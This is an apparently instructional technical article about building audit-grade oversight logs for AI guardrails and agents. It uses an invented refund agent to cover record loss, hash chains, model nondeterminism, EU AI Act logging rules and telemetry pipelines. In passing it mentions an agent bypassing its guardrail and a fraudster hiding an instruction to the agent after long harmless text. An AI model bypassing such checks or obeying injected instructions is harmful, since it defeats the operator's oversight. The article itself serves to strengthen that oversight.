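# Making oversight logs of AI system decisions reliable enough to audit

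## What an oversight log is and why a lost record matters

An oversight log is an organisation's record of an AI system's decisions and the checks on those decisions, kept so that someone can review them later. The decisions are mostly small and frequent, such as a chatbot answering or refusing a question, or an agent (a program driven by a language model that can take actions) issuing a refund, querying a database or sending an e-mail. The reviewer may be an internal auditor, a regulator or a lawyer handling a customer's complaint, and often starts work months after the event. To audit the system, the reviewer compares what it did with what its rules allowed, and can use only the evidence that still exists.

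Most organisations that run such systems already collect telemetry, the measurements and events a system emits that engineers use to monitor its health. Telemetry and an oversight log can hold the same fields and pass through the same software, but a missing entry has different consequences in each.

### The path of one refund

In an invented example, a retailer runs a refund agent that reads customers' messages and can issue refunds through the company's payment system. The agent acts by making a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as "refund 450 dollars on this order". A guardrail sits between the agent and the payment system. It is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or changes an input, an output or a tool call. This guardrail makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, or about 12 a second on average, with a peak of 50 a second.

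Inside the guardrail, the component that reaches the verdict is the decision point. It evaluates each request against a policy ("refunds above 500 dollars need a human") and returns allow, deny or ask a human. The policy may consist of fixed rules, of a second language model that acts as a judge, or of both. One refund leaves traces in several places:

| Step | Who writes | What the record holds | What a reviewer learns |
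|---|---|---|---|
| The model proposes the refund | Agent | Conversation and proposed tool call | What the agent was trying to do |
| The decision point returns "allow" | Decision point | Decision record: input, outcome, policy version, identifier | Whether the refund had permission, and under which rules |
| The agent's software releases the call | Client library | Entry that the call ran | Whether the permitted call went out |
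| Money moves | Payment system | Ledger entry | That 450 dollars left the account, and when |

A reviewer can match the records of a request by its operation identifier, a unique value included in each one. Only the decision record shows who authorized the payment.

If the decision point or its database crashes, a system that fails closed stops the refund, and one that fails open lets it proceed. The same choice applies when the decision point works and only its log is down. A 20-second outage at the peak rate covers 1,000 decisions, so failing closed stalls up to 1,000 requests, while failing open lets up to 1,000 actions run unchecked or unrecorded. A system that fails open can at least store a gap marker, which is an entry showing that an action ran or a period passed without normal decision records.

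### Completeness, integrity, durability and truthfulness

People who call a log "reliable" may mean any of four things, and a log can have one without the others.

Completeness means that every decision in scope has a record. If the guardrail makes 1,000,000 decisions on Tuesday and the log holds 999,999 records, the log is incomplete, however good those records are. Nobody can detect the gap from the log alone, because the true count must come from another source.

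Integrity means the stored records have not changed since the system wrote them. An employee who opens the database and changes a "deny" to an "allow" violates integrity without changing the number of records.

Calling a record durable is meaningful only if we say which failure it survives. For example, a record held in the memory of a separate logging server survives a crash of the agent but is lost if that server loses power.

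Truthfulness means that the record matches what happened. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a decision point for agents that relies on a separate store for its rate counters. When that store went down, the system still reached decisions for roles that it only observed, and it marked the affected rules as "not evaluated" rather than "passed". Had it written "passed", the records would have been false even though they were complete, unaltered and durable. A reader can also misread an accurate record. In the same tests, 287 requests had a decision record but never received an answer, so anyone who takes "allowed" to mean "the refund went out" will sometimes be wrong.

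Integrity gets most of the technical attention, but a log that passes an integrity check can still be missing records. Shaw illustrates this with a $450 refund. The decision point allows the refund and stores the record, and the agent pays. A moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. The log is a hash chain, in which each record carries a fingerprint computed from its own content and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old record breaks every later link. Suppose the refund was record 8,412 and the crash took the last three records. After the restart, the chain ends at 8,409. A verification program finds no gap in the numbers 1 to 8,409 and every fingerprint correct, so it reports success. The next decision becomes record 8,410, and nothing in the chain shows that records were lost.

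The refund example is hypothetical, but Shaw produced the same outcome on a test machine. He set the database to confirm each write before the data had reached the disk, then killed it in five separate runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received were missing, at least one in every run, yet every chain still verified. With the database's normal setting, which confirms a write only after it reaches the disk, five runs lost nothing. All the runs were on one laptop, so the loss rate is weak evidence of how often other systems would lose decisions. But in other systems too, an intact chain can lack a decision that someone has already acted on, because this follows from how the chain works.

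The auditor sees a 450-dollar refund in the payment ledger but no permission for it in the oversight log. The guardrail may have approved the refund and the record was lost in the crash, the agent may have bypassed the guardrail, or someone may have deleted the record. The first case calls for a database fix, the second for an urgent security review, and the third for a disciplinary case, but the auditor cannot tell from the log which one happened.

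### Why telemetry can lose records and an audit cannot

Engineers build telemetry to drop data rather than stall the service it monitors. This is right for their purposes, since a stall does more harm than a gap in a graph. Some recorders built for agents make the same choice. Shaw cites NovaFabric, a recorder of agent runs that is designed never to stall the agent and drops events when it cannot reach its collector.

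Losing a small random share of records barely changes the aggregate statistics that engineers compute from telemetry. Suppose the guardrail denies 2.54% of requests and the log loses a random 1% of the day's million records. The denial rate computed from the remaining 990,000 will typically be off by about 0.002 percentage points, which is too little to notice on a dashboard. But an auditor examining 50 disputed refunds needs the record of each one, and data on other refunds can't replace a missing record. If each refund has a 1% chance of having no record, the chance that at least one of the 50 is missing is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

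Losing records at random does less harm than losing them when something fails. Records tend to disappear when a queue overflows, a database crashes or a network fails, and those are often the moments somebody later wants to examine. In Shaw's runs, all seven lost decisions fell between 2 milliseconds before the kill command and 75 milliseconds after it. At his test rate of 30 requests a second, five windows of that length would contain only about a dozen requests in total, out of more than 11,000.

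Once loss goes together with the thing under study, averages fail as well. Let k be 1 for a decision whose record survives and 0 for one whose record does not, and let y be 1 for a denial and 0 otherwise. The denial rate in the surviving log differs from the true rate by

Cov(k, y) / E[k],

that is, by the covariance between survival and denial, divided by the share of records that survive. If survival has nothing to do with the outcome, the covariance is zero and the average is sound. Now let fraudsters flood the refund agent for ten minutes at the peak rate. That makes 30,000 requests, of which the guardrail denies 20%, or 6,000. The other 970,000 requests of the day see a 2% denial rate, or 19,400 denials. The true rate is 2.54%. If the overload also destroys 80% of the records from those ten minutes, the log has lost 2.4% of its entries but 19% of its denials, and the rate computed from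 it is 2.11%. The attack has largely removed itself from the statistics. An analyst could correct for this by giving the surviving records from those minutes more weight, but only with a count of how many are missing, and the log does not contain that count.

### Why running the model again does not restore the record

A natural way to replace a lost record is to run the request through the guardrail again and record the result. This requires the exact input, and the best copy of it was in the lost record. It also requires the state the guardrail read at the time. The decision point that Shaw studied reads rate counters, budgets and emergency stop switches before each decision, so a refund that fits within the daily budget at 14:05 may exceed it at 14:06. If the guardrail uses only fixed rules, and its input, policy version and state were all preserved elsewhere, rerunning the request shows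 what the policy should have returned. Even this is hard to establish when a language model contributes to the decision.

The model that made a decision may be retired before an auditor reviews the decision. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms on 30 November 2026, after 60 days' notice or slightly more. An auditor reviewing a refund in December that this model judged in October cannot rerun the case on those platforms. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point, but that does not help with an open case.

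Even if the model is still available, running it again may not reproduce the lost decision, because its output involves chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the server draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a judge model would allow a borderline refund in 90% of runs and deny it in 10%. Two independent runs would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A re-run therefore gives the auditor some evidence of how likely each decision was, but doesn't establish which one the model originally made.

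Operators can remove the random draw by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls randomness, to zero, so that the server always takes the most probable token. They can also fix the seed of the random number generator, but neither step guarantees identical output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed controls the sampling but not numerical effects in the serving system. Anthropic warned developers that even a temperature of 0.0 would not give fully deterministic results, and later removed the parameter in the interface version of 21 October 2026.

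Later work builds on an experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. Horace He and colleagues sent one open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

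The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software picks an order of additions to suit the batch size. The number of other requests therefore affects the last digits of the model's scores for each token. This usually doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the model then builds the rest of its text on a different word. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests first alone and then under load. Hundreds of opening tokens commonly matched, but after the first mismatch most pairs of texts diverged almost at once.

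A guardrail that emits a single word, "allow" or "deny", has few chances for a near-tie, so these long texts overstate the problem for it. Studies of verdicts themselves found smaller but not negligible rates of change. Researchers at Meta, in *Jagged Judges* (2026), had nine commercial models judge the same items ten times with identical prompts, at temperature zero where the model accepted the setting. Verdicts changed in 1.1% of cases for the steadiest model and 11.7% for the least steady. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether four smaller open models refused 876 harmful requests. At temperature zero, between 4.9% and 12.0% of the requests got more than one kind of response across five seeds, though part of that comes from inconsistency in the model that classified the responses. At temperature 1.0, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

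The Meta team mostly picked borderline items, so outcomes would surely change less across a full day of ordinary refunds. But disputed decisions are more likely than most to be borderline. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), however, reports that no outcome changed when one Google model was run 1,000 times on each of 100 contested content-moderation cases at a temperature of 0.1. The stated reasoning was unstable in half of the cases. An auditor who re-ran the guardrail to learn why it allowed a refund could therefore get the same outcome, but with reasons that played no part in the original decision.

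Exact repetition is technically possible. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the standard numerical routines with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These versions are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the better of two increased a job's running time from 26 seconds to 42. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured throughput losses of up to 74% from this approach, and recovered much of the loss by padding every batch to one fixed size during text generation. The open-source serving program vLLM now includes a deterministic mode. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta, operators must switch it on, and it supports only certain hardware. Gond and colleagues list auditing among the uses that need determinism, and propose enforcing it only for requests that require it.

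These methods guarantee less than an auditor might hope. The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues holds only when the weights, sampling parameters, seed, hardware, software stack and division of the model across processors are all the same. To re-run a decision months later, an auditor has to reproduce all of these conditions and the input, so somebody must have recorded them at the time. A good decision record would contain these details or point to them. Deterministic serving can therefore help an auditor test an existing record, but it helps much less when the record is missing.

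## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

An auditor might ask in March why the refund agent paid out 620 dollars in December, even though the policy requires refunds above 500 dollars to go to a human. The auditor will want to know which records belong to that refund, which rules were in force, what input the guardrail received, what each rule returned, and who approved the payment and for what amount. A builder can use questions like these to choose the fields of the decision record. A field that wouldn't help answer any likely question takes up space and, if it describes a customer, adds a privacy risk.

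### Fields that answer a reviewer's questions

The software that first receives the customer's request should create the operation identifier and pass it to every other component. Each record also needs its own identifier, because one refund produces several records. If a payment call times out and the agent tries again, both attempts should have the same operation identifier but different attempt numbers, so that a reviewer can tell one refund attempted twice from two separate refunds.

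If the clocks of two guardrail servers differ by 200 milliseconds, their timestamps can't establish the order of decisions closer together than that, and about ten decisions fall within such a window at the peak rate. The order matters when two refunds compete for the last of the daily budget. Each record should give the time in UTC, the clock source and its estimated error, and a sequence number that the server increases by one for each record. To order decisions across servers, the database that holds the budget can number its updates, and each record can copy that number. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed record format for agents, requires that timestamps never run backwards within a session. A server whose clock has just been set back by a correction would break that rule if it recorded the correct time, so sequence numbers are safer for ordering.

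Each record needs the exact model version, because a provider can change the model behind an alias such as "latest". It also needs the policy's version number and a hash (a fingerprint of the file's contents), since someone can edit a policy file without changing its number. For a judge model, the operator also needs to record the prompt and settings such as temperature. Instead of repeating all this in every record, the operator can store it once per deployment in a manifest, together with the hardware and serving software, and put the manifest's hash in each record. Anything that changes between decisions, such as the budget already spent, has to go in the record itself.

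If the judge model gives a reason, the log should label it as the model's output, not as the cause of the decision.

An entry that reads "approved by reviewer 17" doesn't show what the reviewer approved. The reviewer may have approved 620 dollars before the agent requested 6,200. The approval has to contain the exact arguments the reviewer saw, and the decision point has to compare them with the call it is about to release. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, add that an agent must not treat a click in its own interface as sufficient authorization. They want each approval tied to a grant from the authorization server, the service that issues the agent's permissions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share,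 because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. This is a reason for the refund agent's logs to include a copy of the approval screen as well as the click.

### Recording every outcome

The guardrail should write a record whenever a check allows, denies, asks a human, fails with an error or times out. Some teams log only denials, to save space. Such a log would omit every refund the company paid, and an auditor is most likely to ask about those. If a denial record were lost, the denial would also look like an approval.

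The same applies to each rule within a check. Many decision points stop at the first rule that denies a request, so the later rules never run. If the record lists only the rule that failed, a reviewer may assume that the others passed. Each rule needs its own result: passed, failed, error, timed out or not evaluated. For errors and timeouts, the record also needs the consequence. "Fraud judge timed out" means one thing if the guardrail then stopped the refund and another if it let the refund through. (What to do when the record itself cannot be written is a separate design choice.)

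Sharif's format shows how easily different outcomes can be confused. Its outcome field has five values: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. "Success" means that the guardrail authorized the action if the record was written beforehand, but that the action worked if the record was written afterwards. A reader has to check the record's phase field to know which is meant. The format lets a builder list reasons for a denial, but has no field for the rules that ran before an approval.

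The table below shows a completed record for the 620-dollar refund. The guardrail first returned "ask a human", and this record covers its second decision, made after the approval.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Operation identifier | op-7f3a91, attempt 1 | Which other records concern this refund? |
| Record identifier | rec-c20e, number 9,127 from guardrail server 2 | Which component wrote this, and in what order? |
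| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:05:07.648 UTC; network-synchronised clock, error about 5 ms | When did the guardrail decide? |
| Parties | refund-agent 4.2.0, acting for customer c-5518 | Who asked, and for whom? |
| Requested action | issue_refund, order 77120, 620.00 dollars | What would the agent do? |
| Input | Commitment 9b41…; text in the content store | What did the guardrail see? |
| Versions | Refund policy 31; judge model and settings in manifest 212 | Which rules and model applied? |
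| State read | 1,184,300 of 2,000,000 dollars of daily budget spent | What else affected the result? |
| Rule: amount above 500 dollars | Passed, because a matching approval exists | Why did the limit not block it? |
| Rule: daily budget | Passed | Did the budget allow it? |
| Rule: fraud judge | Passed | Did the model object? |
| Rule: repeat claims (observe only) | Not evaluated, counter store unavailable | Which checks did not run? |
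| Human approval | Reviewer r-17 at 14:03:51, for order 77120, 620.00 dollars | Who approved exactly what? |
| Outcome | Allow | What did the guardrail return? |

The payment result needs a later record with the same operation identifier.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These systems include AI for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). A retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that decided claims for public benefits would be, and it would need much the same record.

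Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's draft compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*, misread the article by presenting roughly these four items as the minimum for high-risk systems in general. For other high-risk systems, organizations have to work out the fields themselves, and the Act gives no specific guidance on what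 data to record, according to a guide from the aai-institute.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Providers are the organisations that develop a system or market it under their name. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws can change the period, and Article 19 mentions data protection law in particular.

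None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Article 12 sets no limit on missing records, doesn't require records to survive a crash, and has no rule about tampering. Suppose a guardrail logs every decision on a normal day but drops 80% of its records during an overload. Its provider could argue that the system does "technically allow" recording. A regulator could reply that the article also requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that a log which fails during incidents can't be used to identify risky situations. The regulator's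 reading seems stronger, but the article doesn't specify how much loss is too much. Article 19 helps little, because a duty to keep the logs a system generated hardly covers missing records.

The amending regulation also gives some operators reasons to keep records for longer than six months. It puts certain systems under the supervision of the EU's AI Office, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company and those that are part of very large online platforms. The AI Office can order these operators to retain any data it needs to assess compliance, so they must be able to suspend automatic deletion. It can also fine an operator for supplying incomplete information, which is a reason to declare known gaps when handing over a log. Its power to impose penalties expires five years after an infringement ends, so an operator that deletes everything after six months could be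 investigated in the third year and have no records to support its defence.

### Standards and drafts

Formal standards could supply the detail missing from Article 12, but they are late. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts in 2025. In July 2026 the European Union cited delays in preparing standards as one reason compliance with the Act had become harder than expected. Even a finished standard is voluntary, and it creates a legal presumption of conformity only once the EU has published it as a harmonised standard in the Official Journal. A builder should check there before relying on either document.

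Engineers have also proposed formats in Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts are not binding and expire after six months.

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* gives the most detail on individual fields. The revision of 19 August 2026 is one person's submission, which the IETF has not endorsed. It is not a reliable guide to the law, because it wrongly gives August 2026 as the date when the EU duties begin and places the six-month rule in Article 12 rather than Article 19. It also misdescribes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes.

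The draft from Kasselman and colleagues has more standing, because an IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, AIMS. The last version under the original name, dated 6 July 2026, lists seven minimum items for audit events, though the list may change in AIMS. Kasselman and colleagues also require "durable" logs but don't name a failure that the records must survive.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes separate records for conversations, actions, delegations and permission changes. An ordered series of permission records would let an auditor work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. The revision of 7 September 2026 is an individual draft, and its example records are only illustrations. The IETF had declined a request for a session on the subject on 6 July, according to the history of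 Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*.

| Field | Sharif | Kasselman and colleagues | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier that links records | Required, per session | Required, per transaction or request | In the examples |
| Model version | Optional | Not listed | Not in the examples |
| Policy version | Optional policy reference | Not listed | Not in the examples |
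| Input | Optional hash | Not listed | In conversation records |
| Result of each rule | Optional reasons for denials | Only the risk state behind the decision | Not in the examples |
| Human approval | Optional | Not listed | Separate permission record |

A log could contain all seven items from Kasselman and colleagues and still not show which refund policy was in force. Builders can borrow field names from these drafts, but should choose which fields to record based on their own reviewers' questions.

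### Full text, redaction or hashes

The input is often the most useful field and the most sensitive. A customer explaining a return may mention an address, an illness or a divorce. With the full text, a reviewer can see everything the guardrail processed, including any hidden instruction that a fraudster put in the message. Redaction software can remove names and card numbers before storage, but it misses some and may delete the phrase that triggered a rule. The record should at least state which version of the software was used and mark each removal.

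Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records and uses hashes instead, so anyone who needs the text must keep it in a separate system. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise want formats that let the log hold only a hash of a conversation, with the content stored elsewhere under tighter control. This division suits the refund agent as long as the retailer keeps the text, because a reviewer can use a hash to confirm that a conversation is the original but not to recover a missing one.

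Hashing also doesn't reliably hide content, because an attacker can guess inputs and hash each guess until one matches. Sharif states that nobody can reverse the hash of the content to recover the original, which is true only in the narrow sense that no known method computes the input from the hash. Suppose the log has a plain hash of an eight-digit order number and an amount of up to 500 dollars in whole cents. There are 10⁸ × 50,000, or 5 × 10¹², possible combinations. A high-end graphics card can compute 10 billion hashes a second, so it can try them all in 500 seconds. Someone who already knows the order number needs at most 50,000 guesses, which take no noticeable time.

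A random value solves this. For each text *m*, the software draws a fresh 256-bit random number *r* and puts

*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*)

in the log, where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining the two strings. The result *c* is a commitment: it fixes the text without revealing it. The content store holds *r* and *m*. To check a conversation, an auditor takes both from the store, recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*. Someone with only the log can't test guesses, because they would also have to guess *r*. A single secret key for all records is simpler to manage, but anyone who obtains the key can test guesses against every record.

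### Deletion and access

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their personal data (Article 15) and, in some circumstances, a right to have it erased (Article 17). An organisation can refuse erasure if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims. The retailer may therefore be able to keep some log data after a deletion request, but it needs a reason for each kind of data it keeps. It also has to find a customer's records, normally within a month, so it needs an index from customers to operation identifiers.

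Erasing a record breaks a hash chain and conflicts with append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted record with a tombstone, an entry that keeps the record's identifier, time and original hash so that a verification program can accept the break. But an insider who can write tombstones can also erase an inconvenient approval and label it a privacy request, so the auditor would need separate evidence that the customer asked for the erasure. Sharif also recommends keeping the hash of the deleted content, which could let someone recover the content if it is easy to guess.

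Commitments let the retailer delete a conversation without breaking the chain. The chain covers *c*, so every link still matches after the retailer deletes *r* and *m* from the content store. Nobody can test guesses against what remains, but nobody can verify that conversation again either. Order numbers and customer codes need the same treatment if they must be deleted too, because they can also be traced to a person. For backups, the retailer can encrypt each customer's text and random values under a separate key and destroy every copy of that key on deletion.

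Some model providers offer zero-retention contracts, under which they do not keep prompts and outputs after answering, though the exceptions vary by contract. This limits the damage from a breach at the provider. It also removes a copy that an auditor could compare with the retailer's, so the retailer has to capture the input and the model version during the call. The contract does not stop the retailer from storing prompts and outputs in its own log. If another contract does, the log can still hold rule results, versions and a commitment, but someone else must keep the text and *r* for the commitment to be useful.

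Few people need to read everything recorded. Engineers can usually debug the guardrail from rule results and timings, while a reviewer with an open case needs that customer's conversation. The content store should grant access case by case and log every read. Access tokens, the credentials an agent uses to prove its permissions, should stay out of the log, because anyone who reads a token that is still valid could use it to act as the agent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or hash instead. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared operation identifier lets outside services link an agent's activity, and through it the user's. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it.

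### Retention periods and storage

Sharif recommends keeping records for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. It is more useful to start from how long after a decision someone can question it. If customers can dispute a refund for two years, records kept for six months will be gone before many disputes are raised. The text and the other fields can have different retention periods, because the text is more intrusive and many later questions can be answered with only the versions, the rule results and the approval.

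Assume that the fields of one decision take 2 kilobytes and the conversation takes 6. At 1,000,000 decisions a day, one uncompressed copy needs the following space:

| Stored per decision | One day | Six months (183 days) | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields only, 2 KB | 2 GB | 366 GB | 730 GB | 3.65 TB |
| Conversation only, 6 KB | 6 GB | 1.10 TB | 2.19 TB | 10.95 TB |
| Record at Sharif's recommended maximum, 64 KB | 64 GB | 11.7 TB | 23.4 TB | 116.8 TB |

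Sharif's format also requires validators to reject any record above 256 kilobytes. A builder who puts whole conversations into the record could lose the longest ones, and an attacker could deliberately make a conversation long enough for its record to be rejected. This is another reason to keep conversation text in a separate store.

If the retailer keeps conversations for one year and the other fields for five, it eventually holds 5.84 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, that costs about 117 dollars a month per copy, before charges for indexing and retrieval. Even at the peak of 50 decisions a second, the system writes only 400 kilobytes a second. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason for this retailer to drop or sample records. The stronger reason to delete conversations early is that their theft would harm customers.

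## How ordinary telemetry loses records

Cheap storage helps only if the records reach it. A record of a guardrail's decision passes through several programs before it reaches the database that an auditor searches, and most of them hold it in memory for a while. Many teams build this route with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard with libraries for producing telemetry and moving it between programs. Agent toolkits use it too. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, can export traces, metrics and log events to any system that accepts the OpenTelemetry protocol, according to the company's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*.

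For the refund agent, the route might have seven stages:

1. **Application call.** The guardrail hands the decision to the telemetry library, either as a log record or as a span, an entry that describes one timed operation.
2. **Memory queue.** The library puts the entry in a queue inside the guardrail's own process and returns at once.
3. **Batch exporter.** A background task takes entries from the queue and sends them in batches.
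4. **Collector.** A separate program receives batches from many servers, queues them again and forwards them.
5. **Network.** The batches travel to the company or team that runs the log store.
6. **Ingestion service.** This service checks and converts each entry.
7. **Index.** A database stores the entries and makes them searchable.

This is fire-and-forget logging. The guardrail continues after stage 2, and the refund can go out while its only record is still in memory.

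### Losses inside the guardrail's process

Some records never enter the queue because telemetry libraries can sample, which means keeping only some traces to save space (a trace is the set of spans for one request). The default sampler in OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* keeps every trace that begins in the guardrail, but if another service has already decided whether to keep a trace, the sampler follows that decision. So if the retailer's chat front end keeps 10% of its traces, the guardrail will keep spans for only those requests, even though nobody changed the guardrail's settings.

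Open Policy Agent, an open-source decision point, lets operators write rules that discard decisions before logging. An example rule in its *Decision Logs* drops the records of requests that a policy allowed. Under that rule, the refund agent's log would contain only denials.

A record can also lose fields at this stage. OpenTelemetry limits a span or log record to 128 attributes, or named fields, by default. If a guardrail has 150 rules and stores each result in its own attribute, at least 22 results will be missing from every record.

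The memory queue holds 2,048 entries by default. When it is full, the Go version of the library drops spans unless the developer has configured it to wait, according to OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go*. A crash also destroys whatever is in the queue. At the peak rate, that can be up to 250 spans or 50 log records, plus any batch being sent, because the library sends spans every five seconds and log records every second. The library can usually empty its queue during an orderly shutdown, but not when the operating system kills the process for using too much memory. Some cloud platforms also suspend a process between requests. Its queued records then wait until the process resumes, and are lost if the platform removes the process first.

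Open Policy Agent can lose far more decisions in a crash. By default, it waits 300 to 600 seconds between uploads of its decision log, according to Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*. At the peak rate, that leaves 15,000 to 30,000 decisions in memory just before an upload. If an upload fails, the program keeps the part that failed and retries later. The default buffer has no size limit, so it doesn't overflow, but in a long outage it can grow until the machine runs out of memory.

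Operators can instead choose a buffer that holds a fixed number of decisions and drops the oldest when full. The documentation gives the default size as 10,000, but the same entry also gives it as 100, so operators should set the number themselves. At the peak rate, a 10,000-decision buffer fills in 200 seconds, before the earliest upload. During a sustained peak, the log would therefore lose between a third and two thirds of its decisions, even with nothing broken. Operators can also cap how many decisions per second enter the buffer. With a cap of 40, the refund agent would lose a fifth of its records at the peak, and a flood of fraudulent requests would raise that share.

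### Losses on the way to the index

Exporters usually limit a batch by the number of entries, not by its size in bytes. Laminar, which makes tracing software for agents, warns that agent spans contain whole prompts and tool results, so even a batch with few spans can be very large. Suppose each span takes 10 kilobytes and the receiver rejects anything above 4 megabytes. At the peak rate in normal operation, a batch has 250 spans and takes 2.5 megabytes. After an outage, the exporter sends its backlog in full batches of 512 spans. Each takes 5.1 megabytes, so the receiver rejects them and the backlog is lost.

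Other tools shorten large entries instead of losing them. The exporter in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which sends traces to the company in the background every few seconds, limits each field to 100,000 bytes and marks text it has cut. A fraudster could exploit such a limit by putting an instruction to the agent after a long stretch of harmless text. Open Policy Agent limits an upload to 32,768 bytes after compression. If one decision is too large, the program removes the stored results of the policy's outside lookups, such as a web request for a customer's fraud score. A reviewer would need these results to replay the decision, and the program records them only if the operator has turned that on.

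The collector has its own queue, which holds 1,000 batches by default. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* lists several ways the collector can lose data. When the queue is full, the collector drops new data. If the destination stays unavailable, the collector stops retrying the oldest data after five minutes and discards it. If the collector crashes, it loses everything in memory. The queue limit counts batches regardless of their size, so adding servers can fill the queue sooner. If one guardrail server sends a batch every second, the queue can hold almost 17 minutes of log records. If ten servers share the same traffic and each sends a smaller batch every second, the queue fills in 100 seconds, unless the collector merges the batches.

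Network problems mostly cause loss indirectly, by making exporters wait until their retries run out or their queues fill. If the network drops the reply to a successful delivery, the exporter sends the batch again and creates duplicates.

An ingestion service may reject entries that exceed a rate limit or are malformed. The OpenTelemetry protocol lets a receiver accept a batch while rejecting some of its entries, so a program that only checks whether the request succeeded will miss the rejections. The index can also reject entries. If one version of the guardrail writes an amount as 620.00 and another writes "620 dollars", an index that stores amounts as numbers may reject the second.

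A slow index can cause losses several stages earlier. Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch database, says that when Elasticsearch can't index data fast enough, the collector's queue fills and data is lost. That queue was off by default in versions 9.0 to 9.2. Since version 9.3 it has been on by default, and new data waits for space when it is full. This protects data inside the collector, but the guardrail's exporter then has to wait too, and the queue feeding that exporter still drops entries by default. Waiting prevents loss only if every earlier stage also waits or can store its records durably.

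### What signals a loss leaves

| Stage | Loss | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Application call | Sampling | Counter of spans started, with the label "DROP" |
| Application call | Discard rule in Open Policy Agent | None in the decision log |
| Application call | Masking in Open Policy Agent | List of erased or changed fields in the record |
| Memory queue | Queue full | Counter with the label "queue_full" |
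| Memory queue | Process killed | None from the queue |
| Batch exporter | Field too long, in OpenAI's exporter | "[truncated]" in the field |
| Collector | Queue full | Queue size at capacity; "sending queue is full" in Elastic's logs |
| Collector | Crash with memory queue only | A restart, but no count of lost records |
| Network | Retries run out | Counter of failed exports, with the cause |
| Ingestion service | Some entries refused | Counter of failed exports, with the label "rejected" |
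| Index | Indexing too slow | Full queues and failed exports at earlier stages |

The counters in the guardrail's process are easy to misread. OpenTelemetry defines a span as successfully processed once the library starts to export it, so an engineer who watches only the counter of processed spans would see no failures even if the collector refused every batch. A separate counter shows the results of exports, but a successful export may mean only that the collector stored the batch in memory. The definitions of these counters are still in development, so builders should check which ones their library provides.

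The counters are also telemetry, and the library exports them once a minute by default, so a process that drops 1,000 records and then crashes may also lose the count of dropped records. Even if the count is exported, it doesn't show which refunds are missing.

### How long a queue lasts

| Component | Default buffer | Default sending interval | When full |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry library, spans | 2,048 spans | 5 seconds | Drops spans |
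| OpenTelemetry library, log records | 2,048 records | 1 second | Drops records |
| OpenTelemetry Collector | 1,000 batches | Continuous; retries for 5 minutes | Drops new data |
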